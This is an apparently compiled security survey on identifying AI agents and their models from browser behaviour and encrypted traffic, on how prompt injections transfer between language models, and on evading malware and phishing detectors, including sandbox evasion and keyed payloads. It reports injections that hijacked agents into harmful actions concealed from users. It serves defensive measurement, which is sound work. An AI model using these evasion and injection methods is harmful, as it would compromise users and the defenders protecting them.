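A website can see a visitor's network traits from the first request, but it needs more time to observe behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured what each kind of signal contributes to identification. They ran six agents through a set of short web tasks 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers.

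| Signals available to the classifier | F1 over a full session |
|---|---|
| Connection settings | 0.74 |
| Request headers | 0.79 |
| Timing of requests | 0.85 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.00 |
| All four | 1.00 |

After only three requests, the combined classifier had a macro-F1 above 0.60, mostly because of the headers and connection settings. But the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical at the network level, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from connection settings or headers alone. It could tell the three apart by their pointer and keyboard use.

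The perfect score for behaviour may partly reflect the test's design, because the features recorded which pages each visitor opened and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The people all used the researchers' laptop, so their network traits came from a single computer. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal a particular computer or browser, the scores for connection settings and headers fell only slightly, to 0.71 and 0.74. They did not test newer versions of the agents, or agents whose operators were trying to defeat the classifier.

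Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier still told them apart. It was identifying the harness, so testing whether it can identify the model requires keeping the harness the same.

### Identifying the model from its actions

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether websites can identify an AI agent and its model in *Known By Their Actions*. They connected 14 models to a harness called Midscene.js, which gives a model only screenshots. The models attempted 1,050 tasks, once each, in four sets. In two sets they researched questions on Wikipedia, and in the other two they looked for products on Amazon. A script logged every click, keystroke, scroll and page change, and the researchers condensed each session into 41 features, such as the average gap between clicks and how far down the page the agent scrolled. They used half the tasks for training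 and a quarter for testing.

The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Scores for single models varied much more, from 45.4% for a small GLM model on a shopping set to 97.4% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models on a Wikipedia set. The researchers' headline figure of 96% is for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on the other Wikipedia set. An operator therefore needs the score for their own model, which could be far above or below the average.

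A model's skill did not predict how recognisable it was. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.69, while UI-TARS, a small model built for operating computers, answered 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.90.

Timing features were the most useful, including the pause before the first action, the average gap between clicks and how much the gaps varied. Because timing can also depend on the server, the classifier may have been recognising the servers rather than the models. To check, the researchers ran three models on two serving programs, trained the classifier on data from one program and tested it on data from the other. It still achieved a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.84. They did not vary the hardware or its location, either of which could also change the timing.

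A site also needs to watch for a while before it can name the model:

| Events observed | Average macro-F1 | Models with an F1 of at least 0.5, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13.0 |
| Whole session | 0.75 | 13.8 |

The model counts are averages over the four task sets. An attacker who has to choose what to serve on the first page would mostly be guessing which model is visiting, although the most recognisable model already had an F1 of 0.81 after ten events. The attacker could identify the model much more reliably if they could wait until the agent had searched and opened several results.

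Every model made the same number of visits in this test, but in real traffic some models visit more often than others. A classifier might, for example, find 80% of a model's sessions and wrongly attribute 2% of other models' sessions to it. With 14 equally common models, about 75% of the sessions attributed to that model would be its own. If the model made up only 1% of visits, the figure would be 29%. Rare models are therefore harder to identify than the published scores suggest, and popular models are easier to identify.

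### Where identification breaks down

A classifier that works well in one setting can fail completely in another. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by changing the harness, the task or the website between training and testing. For the harness test, they ran six of the models with Browser Use as well as Midscene.js.

| What changed | Macro-F1 with no change | After the change | After training on both |
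|---|---|---|---|
| Harness (guessing: 0.17) | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Task on the same site (guessing: 0.07) | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Website (guessing: 0.07) | 0.73–0.79 | 0.26–0.30 | not reported |

Changing the harness reduced the classifier's accuracy to roughly chance. It had learned how each model behaves in one harness, and those patterns didn't help it identify models in the other. Pooling sessions from both harnesses restored most of the accuracy.

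An unfamiliar harness therefore protects a model from identification only until an attacker collects sessions from that harness. Collecting them is easy with an open-source harness, and with a commercial agent it may take only a subscription and a website to send the agent to. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected all their data in about three days, with $2,890 in model fees, and retraining the classifier took about three seconds. An attacker could also identify the harness first, using signals like those in Wang and colleagues' study, and then apply a classifier trained for that harness. If the first step is right 93% of the time and the second 75%, both are right about 70% of the time.

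Attackers have more trouble with models missing from the training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could tell its sessions from those of the known models. Most models had an AUC above 0.60, which is weak given that guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had trained on it, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four task sets. On those sets, its sessions tended to look more familiar to the classifier than those of the models in the training data. A site will therefore often mistake a new model for one in its training data.

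The study also assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent, and it included no people or ordinary bots. A real site would first have to detect the agents, and its mistakes would carry over to model identification. Suppose a site gets 950 visits from people and 50 from agents, and its detector flags 48 of the agents and 19 of the people. The model classifier then receives 67 sessions, more than a quarter of them human, and a closed-set classifier will assign a model to every one.

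### Random delays and fixed procedures

Because classifiers rely heavily on timing, an operator might make the agent pause for a random time between actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions, and that longer delays reduced it more. But when they retrained the classifier on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy on all four task sets by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they used keys like Enter. Delays also make the user wait longer, since a five-second pause before each of 50 actions adds more than four minutes.

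The researchers then tried to make the models behave alike by instructing them all to start with one short search, inspect results in order, avoid revisiting pages and stop after choosing a product. They tested this on a shopping set with four models, so random guessing would score 0.25.

| Classifier trained on | Agents with ordinary instructions | Agents with the fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
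| Ordinary instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| The fixed procedure | not reported | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The procedure lowered the existing classifier's macro-F1 from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining raised it to 0.955, slightly above its original value. Testing only the existing classifier could therefore mislead an operator into thinking that the procedure works. Perhaps the procedure removed some of the variation within each model's sessions, making the remaining differences between models clearer.

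Both countermeasures force an attacker to collect new data, which could make them worthwhile if the operator keeps the procedure private and changes it often. They offer little protection for an agent that anyone can buy and observe. The procedure also depends on models following it. A harness could instead enforce identical timing and click positions, but the researchers did not test that.

### What someone on the network can learn

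Internet providers and office networks have different evidence to work with than websites do. Encryption hides the content of traffic from them, but they can still measure the size, direction and timing of the packets. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic between users and 50 specialised agents, such as ones that find research papers. Searching, running code and generating an image each produce a recognisable pattern of bursts and pauses, and a classifier used these patterns to identify the agent with a macro-F1 of 0.866. When agents outside the training data could also appear, the median F1 for the 50 agents was above 0.80.

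The same patterns can also reveal information about the user. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 broad occupational groups each of 49 real users belonged to, based on the set of agents that user preferred. The right group was among their top three guesses for 69.1% of the users, compared with 25% for picking three groups at random.

Network traffic can reveal the model too. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models and identified the model with a balanced accuracy (average recall across the models) of 97.7%. Most of the signal came from bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. In one comparison, burst features alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all the features together. They could still distinguish two models built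 on the same base because further training had changed how one of them answered.

Increasing the number of candidates from five to 20 lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 92%. Rewording the prompts lowered it more, from 93.2% to 69.5%. But that classifier was trained on the original prompts, and given Lugoloobi and colleagues' results, the protection may not survive retraining. However, the researchers ran every model on their own server, and a commercial service that handles many customers at once might produce less regular traffic.

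*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on staff computers, concludes from this line of work that agents' behaviour can in principle be learned from network traffic. Operators can obscure the traffic by adding dummy packets, sending data in batches or smoothing out the flow, though this slows the agent and uses more bandwidth. These measures hide nothing from the website, which still receives every click, so operators have to test exposure to the network and to the website separately.

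### Measuring an agent's exposure before release

An operator can take the place of a curious or hostile site owner and run the same tests on their own agent:

1. **Build at least two test websites**, each with several tasks and a script that logs requests, browser attributes and actions. Reserve one task and one whole site for testing.
2. **Collect sessions from realistic alternatives.** Run the agent with its real model and with every other model an outsider would consider. Add competing agents, and people using their own computers. Lugoloobi and colleagues got close to their best results with under a third of their training data, or about 50 sessions per model on most task sets. The test set should be larger, because with 75 sessions a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.
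3. **Keep computers and people separate.** Put all the sessions from one computer or person into either training or testing. Otherwise the classifier may recognise the laptop.
4. **Train one classifier for each question**: whether the visitor is automated, which product it is, and which model drives it. Test browser attributes, network traits and actions alone and then together, to find out which signal gives the agent away.
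5. **Report precision and recall for the agent's own model**, after 10, 50 and 100 events and for whole sessions. Recalculate precision for the share of visits the model is likely to have on real sites, and report how many people the first classifier flags.
6. **Leave the agent's model out of the training data** and record which model the classifier names instead. This shows what a site would conclude in the days after release.
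7. **Turn on each countermeasure and retrain.** Record new sessions with the countermeasure on, train a fresh classifier on them, and judge the countermeasure by that classifier's score.
8. **Record the encrypted traffic as well**, on the user's side and between the agent and its model, and test it in the same way.

The results apply only to the model and harness tested, so an operator should repeat the test with each major update. If a retrained classifier can still identify the model, it is safest to assume that hostile sites can too.

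## Measuring what an attacker gains by knowing the model

An operator who finds that outsiders can identify their model needs to know how much that helps an attacker. In the published experiments, attackers gained a great deal from having a copy of the model but often little from knowing only its family.

### Fooling some models and sparing others

Selective fooling means changing an input as little as possible so that chosen models give a wrong label while the others still give the right one. Khan and colleagues wrote this as a search for the smallest change δ:

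minimise ‖δ‖ subject to fᵢ(x + δ) = uᵢ for every model i

Here x is the original input, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and fᵢ(x + δ) is the label that model i gives the altered input. The label uᵢ is a wrong label if the attacker wants to fool model i and the true label if the attacker wants to spare it. The friend-safe examples of Kwon and colleagues are the simplest case, with one "enemy" model to fool and one "friend" to spare.

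Labels change abruptly, which gives a search program little to follow. Khan and colleagues therefore minimised a smoother substitute, known as a proxy loss:

J(x′) = Σᵢ ‖pᵢ(x′) − eᵢ‖²

Here, pᵢ(x′) lists the probabilities that model i assigns to the possible labels, and eᵢ is a list with 1 for the label the attacker chose for that model and 0 for the rest. J reaches zero when every model assigns probability 1 to the attacker's chosen label for it.

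Suppose the attacker wants Model A to classify a handwritten 0 as a 9 and Model B to classify it correctly. At some point in the search, A assigns a probability of 0.6 to "9" and 0.4 to "0", while B assigns 0.1 to "9" and 0.9 to "0". Then J = 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.34. Nearly all of that comes from A, so the next pixel changes will mostly raise A's probability for "9".

The researchers tested this on their five nearly identical digit classifiers. They used four in the search and held out the fifth to see whether the attacks also fooled it. Four classifiers form 15 groups of one or more, and 14 of those groups leave out at least one of the four. For each group, the researchers altered 25 pictures of a zero so that the group would classify them as nines. Both search methods succeeded on every picture for every group.

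Designing an attack to spare known models did not protect unknown ones. In a smaller test, a third classifier's average confidence in the true label was 0.778 after an attack meant to fool one classifier and spare another, compared with 0.843 after an ordinary attack meant only to fool one classifier.

The search needed full access to every classifier, including those the attack was meant to spare, and the attacker could set each pixel directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an outsider could easily find such inputs.

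### What the family name is worth

Oh and colleagues measured what an attacker gains by identifying a model before attacking it. They worked out which of five design families a photo classifier belonged to, added faint perturbations to 100 photos, and counted how many the classifier then got wrong.

| What the attacker knew | Models used to build the attack | Photos misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the model nor its family | One from each family | 82.2% |
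| The predicted family | Members of that family | 85.7% |
| The true family | Members of that family | 86.2% |
| The exact model | The target itself | 100% |

Predicting the target model's family added 3.5 percentage points, while having a copy of the exact model added 17.8.

The raw rates overstate the attacks' success because the classifiers also made mistakes on unaltered photos. Their error rate on those photos ranged from 28% to 38%, depending on the family, and averaged about 31%. Assuming the attacks left those mistakes in place, the generic attack caused errors on about 74% of the photos the classifiers had originally gotten right, and the attack on the predicted family caused errors on about 79%.

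The sample was also small. With 100 photos, a rate near 82% is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, about twice the 3.5-point gain from predicting the family. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would take about 1,700 photos per attack, or fewer if both attacks used the same photos.

The average also combines very different results for different families. Against ResNet classifiers, attacks built on other ResNets succeeded 87% of the time and the generic attack 75%. Against SqueezeNet classifiers, attacks built on the right family did worse than the generic attack, at 64% compared with 70%. This may be because the collection contained only two SqueezeNets, so the attacker had only one other SqueezeNet to build attacks on.

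### How accurate the identification has to be

An attacker who tailors an attack risks guessing the wrong model. Let a be the accuracy of the identification, s the attack's success rate after a right guess, m its success rate after a wrong guess, and g the success rate of a generic attack. Tailoring pays when

a·s + (1 − a)·m > g

As long as s is greater than m, this is the same as

a > (g − m) / (s − m)

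For ResNet, s is 87 and g is 75. Attacks built on the other four families misled ResNet classifiers 39, 57, 47 and 76% of the time, so m averages 54.75. The break-even accuracy is (75 − 54.75) / (87 − 54.75), or about 63%. The same calculation with Oh and colleagues' figures gives very different answers for the other families:

| Target family | Right guess (s) | Wrong guess (m) | Generic attack (g) | Accuracy needed |
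|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87% | 54.75% | 75% | 63% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 52% | 80% | 74% |
| VGG | 96% | 67.25% | 93% | 90% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 95% | 72.25% | 93% | 91% |
| SqueezeNet | 64% | 58.5% | 70% | Tailoring never pays |

If Oh and colleagues' 90.4% accuracy in identifying a model's family held for every family, tailoring would clearly help the attacker against ResNet and DenseNet, make almost no difference against the two VGG families, and hurt the attacker against SqueezeNet. Correcting for clean error doesn't change these thresholds, because it shifts and rescales s, m and g in the same way.

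Some wrong guesses reduce the attacker's success much more than others. An attacker who mistakes a ResNet for a DenseNet still succeeds 76% of the time, slightly more often than with the generic attack, but one who mistakes it for a SqueezeNet succeeds only 39% of the time. If every wrong guess reduced success to 39%, the attacker would need to guess correctly 75% of the time instead of 63%. An operator should therefore calculate m from the mistakes outsiders actually make when identifying the model.

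The rule assumes a single attempt. An attacker who can submit as many files as they like can try a version for each candidate model without first identifying which one is in use. The rule also leaves out the drawbacks of identifying the model, such as the risk that the operator notices the queries.

To apply it to their own detector, an operator needs malicious inputs that the detector normally catches, so that clean errors aren't counted as successful evasions. They then build three kinds of attack on those inputs: one using the closest model an outsider could obtain, one using models that outsiders confuse with the real one, and one using a mixture of public models. These attacks give s, m and g respectively, and the identification tests from the previous two sections give a. The closer g is to s, the less the operator gains by hiding the model.

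### How prompt injections transfer between language models

The same measurement is possible for language models. A prompt injection is text that an attacker writes into material a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model will take it as an instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

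The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

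Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. An attacker who doesn't know the target can therefore do well with an attack that has already beaten a robust model. Such attacks take more attempts to find. At the competition's success rates, one success took about 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Knowing that a target is weak may therefore mainly save the attacker effort.

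The competition probably made transfer look somewhat easier than it is, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others and could see the whole conversation their text would be inserted into. The top row of the table is also based on only 44 attacks.

Two smaller studies found the same asymmetry. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which is unrelated to the fingerprinting method TRAP, checked whether tasks on which an injection hijacked one model were also hijacked on others. Of the tasks hijacked on GPT-5, an average of 82.5% were also hijacked on the other models. Some tasks may be easy to hijack on any model, which would raise that figure.

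*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested instructions planted in scientific papers to raise the scores given by AI reviewers. Instructions written by GPT-5 raised scores by 2.19 to 2.72 points on three different models, and had slightly more effect on DeepSeek's model than on GPT-5. Instructions written by DeepSeek's model raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points.

Some injections work on a wide range of models. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An operator gains almost nothing by hiding which model it uses from an attacker with such a template.

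Other results point to weaknesses specific to one model. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) compared several ways of producing injections, including one that uses a model's internal calculations to choose each token:

| Target model | Injections optimised on Qwen2.5 | Starting prompts, not optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 58.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2 | 20.7% | 60.6% |
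| Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 | 5.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7% | 23.2% |

The optimised injections did about as well as the starting prompts on Qwen2.5 and far worse on every other model. This fits the guardrail study by Shi and colleagues, in which optimised pictures seldom worked on any model but the intended one. How an attacker builds an attack seems to affect its transfer at least as much as the choice of target does. Optimisation can exploit quirks of one model's parameters, while a persuasive instruction in ordinary language relies on behaviour that many models share. But attacks in ordinary language don't always transfer. In the same comparison, injections by human experts succeeded 73.4% of the time on Qwen2.5 and never on GPT-4o-mini.

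Model family may also be a poor guide to whether an attack transfers. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that waste the operator's computing power by making a model produce extremely long answers. Prompts built for one Llama-based model transferred poorly within the Llama family but well to models fine-tuned on the same data. The study used a single source model and a different kind of attack, so it only hints that shared training data can matter more than model family.

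Model updates also change the figures. On the competition's replayed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time. An operator who measures s, m and g for a language model should repeat the measurement whenever the provider replaces the model.

### Three products that researchers targeted

In the best-known attacks on commercial detectors, the researchers already knew which product they were targeting. They succeeded by obtaining the model or building a good copy of it.

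Google's Chrome browser includes a classifier that checks web pages for signs of phishing. It runs on the user's computer, so anyone can inspect it. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues extracted its 2,130 scoring rules from Chromium, the open-source version of the browser. Google had hashed the words and page features in the rules, turning each one into a code that is hard to reverse. The researchers hashed words from large public text collections and looked for matching codes, which let them fully recover 84.8% of the rules.

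The filter added up the weights of the rules that a page matched, converted the total to a score between 0 and 1, and classified pages scoring 0.5 or more as phishing. One imitation of a bank's login page scored 0.9986. Adding six terms that the filter associated with legitimate pages lowered the score to 0.2784, and removing four suspicious features instead lowered it to 0.4591. Liang and colleagues got all 100 of their real phishing pages past the filter with each method.

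Google later changed the filter, though not necessarily because of this attack. For *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues tracked the filter for three years. In September 2020 they found that Google's servers had begun to set the threshold, and Google later added a second classifier based on a page's appearance. After they reported in 2021 that detection was weak, Google agreed and said it was working on improvements.

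The changes did not stop attackers who could inspect the code. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues reported in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that the 2016 technique still worked on the older classifier. They also copied the new image classifier from the browser's memory and rebuilt it so they could calculate which pixels to change. They then altered 135 phishing pages that the classifier had been catching, and all of them evaded detection. Each page took an average of 10.7 minutes to prepare.

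That perfect success rate applies only to pages the classifier would otherwise have caught. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome's on-device detection caught only 14% of phishing sites. So for a typical phishing page, tailoring could add at most 14 percentage points to an attacker's chance of getting past this one defence.

In 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber analysed the engine and model of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program that uses machine learning to detect malware. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported that they found the model had a strong bias in favour of one video game. When they added a selected list of text strings to the end of malicious files, the product failed to detect all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

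CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, cited a reported success rate of about 85% and Cylance's own figure of 50%. It judged that the attack would take little effort at either rate, because the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware. It attributed the flaw to the model relying too heavily on specific details, in a design meant to recognise trusted programs.

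The researchers called their method universal because the same strings worked on many files. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the word and said the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Three days after the disclosure, the company had fixed the scoring on its own servers and was preparing an update for customers' computers. Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that the company added controls to the component that reads files, strengthened the model and removed some of the features it relied on. Cylance stated in CERT/CC's *Cylance Affected* (2019) that customers had received the patch automatically.

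The third attack, on Proofpoint's email filter, needed no access to the product's code. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, so an outsider could collect the scores, train a copy of the classifier, and use the copy to find out what gives an email a better score (public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634). Removing the scores from the headers would make copying harder, but an outsider could still learn something from which messages are delivered.

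If the model runs on customers' computers, an attacker can get the exact model, so the operator should plan for the 100% row of Oh and colleagues' results rather than the 85.7% row. If it runs only on the operator's servers, outsiders have to work from its answers, which is much easier when those answers include detailed scores.

### Replaying suspicious inputs on several models

A defender can look for selective attacks by saving a suspicious input exactly as the detector received it and running it through several other models. If the defender's own detector classifies the input as harmless and most of the others classify it as malicious, someone should examine it. The saved copy is essential for web pages, because a server may send something different the second time.

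Models also often disagree on inputs that nobody has tailored to a particular model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails on the same 1,445 prompts, 935 that they should have refused and 510 that they should have allowed. Their overall accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. The LlamaGuard models allowed 97 to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones. An operator who compared the LlamaGuard model that caught 21.8% with a guardrail that catches 80% would see them disagree on at least 58% of harmful prompts.

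Two guardrails may also disagree simply because one was trained on similar prompts. In Young's study, the most accurate guardrail, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of prompts newly written for the study. Young suspects that some of the published prompts were in its training data.

An operator needs a baseline, which they get by running the same group of models on ordinary malicious inputs and ordinary harmless ones and recording how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Only combinations that are rare in both sets should raise an alarm.

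Even a low rate of disagreement produces many false alarms if the operator replays everything. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs a day, 20 of which are selective attacks. The models disagree on three-quarters of those attacks and on 2% of everything else. The operator gets 15 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones.

It makes more sense to replay only inputs that already look suspicious, such as those that users report or that score just below the threshold. Suppose 500 inputs qualify, including 12 of the 20 attacks. Borderline inputs cause more disagreement, say 10%, so the operator gets 9 real alarms and about 49 false ones. A small team could check 58 inputs a day, but the test would miss the other 11 attacks.

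A single replay of an attack on a language model can mislead. Many of the injections that succeeded in Dziemian and colleagues' competition failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. If an attack works on half of its runs, one replay will miss it half the time, while five replays will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The operator should run every model the same number of times and compare how often each one fails. If the target is an agent, this means running it in an isolated copy of its environment, without real accounts, and comparing what it does.

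Agreement between the models does not prove that an input is harmless. The injections that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time. If an attack had a 60% chance of succeeding against each of three comparison models independently, it would succeed against all three 22% of the time, and comparing the models would not reveal it. The real figure would probably be higher, because models tend to fail on the same inputs.

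An adaptive attacker can also try to make the comparison models agree. One of the 15 groups in Khan and colleagues' experiment contained all four classifiers, and the same search fooled all of them at once. The search required full access to each classifier, so the operator should keep the list of comparison models private and include some that outsiders cannot download.

When an alarm turns out to come from a malicious input, the operator can again use ordinary malicious inputs of the same type as controls, to tell whether the attacker tailored the input to the detector or the detector is generally weak against inputs of that type.

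## Comparing the analysis sandbox with real machines

Running one input through several models can expose an attack tailored to one of them. To expose malware that behaves differently depending on the machine, an auditor instead needs to run the same program on different machines. This also tests the detector, because many malware detectors are trained on sandbox recordings and then have to work on endpoints.

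### How a detector learns from a sandbox

A behavioural detector classifies a program by its trace, a log of what the program does while running, such as creating files, changing Windows settings and starting other programs. To train one, a security firm collects known malicious and harmless programs, runs each in a sandbox for a minute or two, and saves the trace. A learning algorithm then finds patterns that separate the two groups.

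A simple version counts every pair of neighbouring items in the trace. For example, the file path a/b/c.jpg gives the pairs a–b, b–c and c–jpg. A neural network takes the counts and returns a score.

Researchers still rely on sandboxes because they produce traces safely and in bulk. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) trains and tests its classifier on sandbox runs, and *Trident* (2026) uses sandbox reports on 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs. In one of *Trident*'s tests, Google's Gemini 3 flagged about 96% of the malicious programs and 9% of the harmless ones from such reports. Results like these measure detection on sandbox reports, which an endpoint detector never receives. It can't delay a user's program while a sandbox runs it, so it has to classify the trace from the user's own machine.

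Malware that does very little in the sandbox causes two problems. First, the detector gives the wrong verdict because the trace contains nothing malicious. Second, if the firm later learns from other evidence that the program is malware, it may add the trace to its training data with the label "malicious". From enough such examples, a detector can learn that doing very little is a sign of malware.

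### What malware checks for

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The ATT&CK entry *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019) describes three broad kinds of check for a sandbox. Some look for virtual hardware, because most sandboxes are virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Others look for signs that a person uses the machine, and the third kind concerns time.

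Malware can wait until the sandbox stops recording, or it can detect the sandbox by timing an operation that monitoring slows down. Some sandboxes speed up the clock to skip the wait, so malware may also compare clocks before and after a pause to detect this. MITRE's entry on timing, *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2020), includes real cases of malware that pauses for only 20 seconds. It also includes SUNBURST, the malware in the SolarWinds attack, which lay dormant for up to two weeks, and Crimson, which can wait until at least 15 days after installation before it downloads its final payload.

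Estimates of how common such checks are depend on what counts as evasion. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) examined 183,340 Windows programs with a tool that recognised 53 evasive techniques and neutralised them so that the programs would keep running. The share of malware using at least one of these techniques rose from about 30% in 2016 to over 40% in 2020. IBM Research cites a 2018 figure of 98%, which counts evasion of any kind and degree.

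Checks for virtual machines became less common over the period that Maffia and colleagues studied. They suggest that malware avoiding virtual machines would now lose victims, because companies run so many real servers on them. Sandboxes have also become harder to detect. In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) tried 228 publicly known checks on four major sandboxes, and only 17 worked on any of them, though an attacker needs just one that works.

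### Payloads that unlock only on their target

MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* (2019) distinguishes guardrails from sandbox evasion. Malware that evades sandboxes runs unless it finds a known sign of one, while malware with a guardrail runs only if it finds a value expected on its target, such as a particular network name. (These guardrails are unrelated to the ones that screen language models.) Making a sandbox look like an ordinary computer can defeat sandbox evasion but not a guardrail, because an ordinary computer isn't the target. MITRE advises against trying to block execution guardrails, since they may keep malware from running on machines the attacker didn't mean to hit.

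Environmental keying strengthens the guardrail with encryption. The attacker picks values that exist on the target, computes a key from them, and encrypts the payload (the part of the program that does the harm) with that key:

key = H(v₁, v₂, …)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values, and H is a function that turns them into a key. On each machine, the program reads the same kinds of value, computes a key and tries to decrypt the payload. On any machine but the target, the key is wrong and the payload stays encrypted.

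Reading the code therefore no longer reveals the hidden branch. An analyst can learn which kinds of value the program collects, but not which values unlock the branch. The sub-entry on keying in MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* lists two groups known to use it, APT41 and Equation, and several malware programs.

The strength of this protection depends on how hard the values are to guess. Some of this malware derives its key from the serial number that Windows reports for a disk volume, which has 32 bits and so about 4.3 billion possible values. If the key depends on nothing else, an analyst making a million guesses a second will find it within 72 minutes. At the same rate, trying every combination of two independent values of that size would take more than half a million years.

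IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) demonstrated keying with a neural network. It hid the WannaCry ransomware in a video-conferencing program that worked normally and passed camera images to the network. When the network recognised one particular person's face, its output supplied the key to decrypt the ransomware. An analyst who examined the network would struggle to tell whether the trigger was a face, whose face it was, or what the payload did.

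Ordinary keying needs an exact match, whereas a neural network can recognise a face that looks slightly different in every picture. But DeepLocker was a proof of concept, and in 2018 IBM Research had not seen malware of this kind in real attacks. The real cases in MITRE's entry on keying use simpler values, such as computer names and disk serial numbers, and none involves a neural network.

A keyed payload will almost never unlock in a sandbox, so the best chance of seeing it run is on an endpoint. IBM Research recommended monitoring how programs behave across users' devices and flagging unexpected actions. This requires a detector that works well on those devices.

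### How much accuracy is lost outside the sandbox

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how well machine-learning detectors that classify programs by their behavior work on real machines. It uses about a million traces that a security vendor recorded on its customers' Windows computers, in over 100 countries, between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones. The vendor's earlier checks had not determined whether these programs were malicious, so its software recorded their behavior while people used them.

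The researchers also collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes, all from around the same time. They kept only the kinds of action that all three sources recorded. They trained on programs first seen before 1 April 2018 and tested on later ones. A test program counted as malicious if more than five antivirus engines flagged it in a scan years later.

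They tried three designs. The figures here are for the simplest, which counts pairs and did best on endpoints. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless test programs. Many programs had run on several endpoints, so they picked one trace per program at random from its first day, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

The last three columns below apply the results to 10,000 programs, of which 100 are malicious:

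| Training traces | Test traces | True-positive rate | Malicious programs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | about 17% | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | about 49% | 49 | 99 | 33% |

A firm that tested its detector only in the sandbox would expect it to miss 5 malicious programs, but on real machines it would miss 83. Its staff might not notice, because the detector would still raise 116 alarms, and they could mistake the drop from the expected 194 for a decline in attacks.

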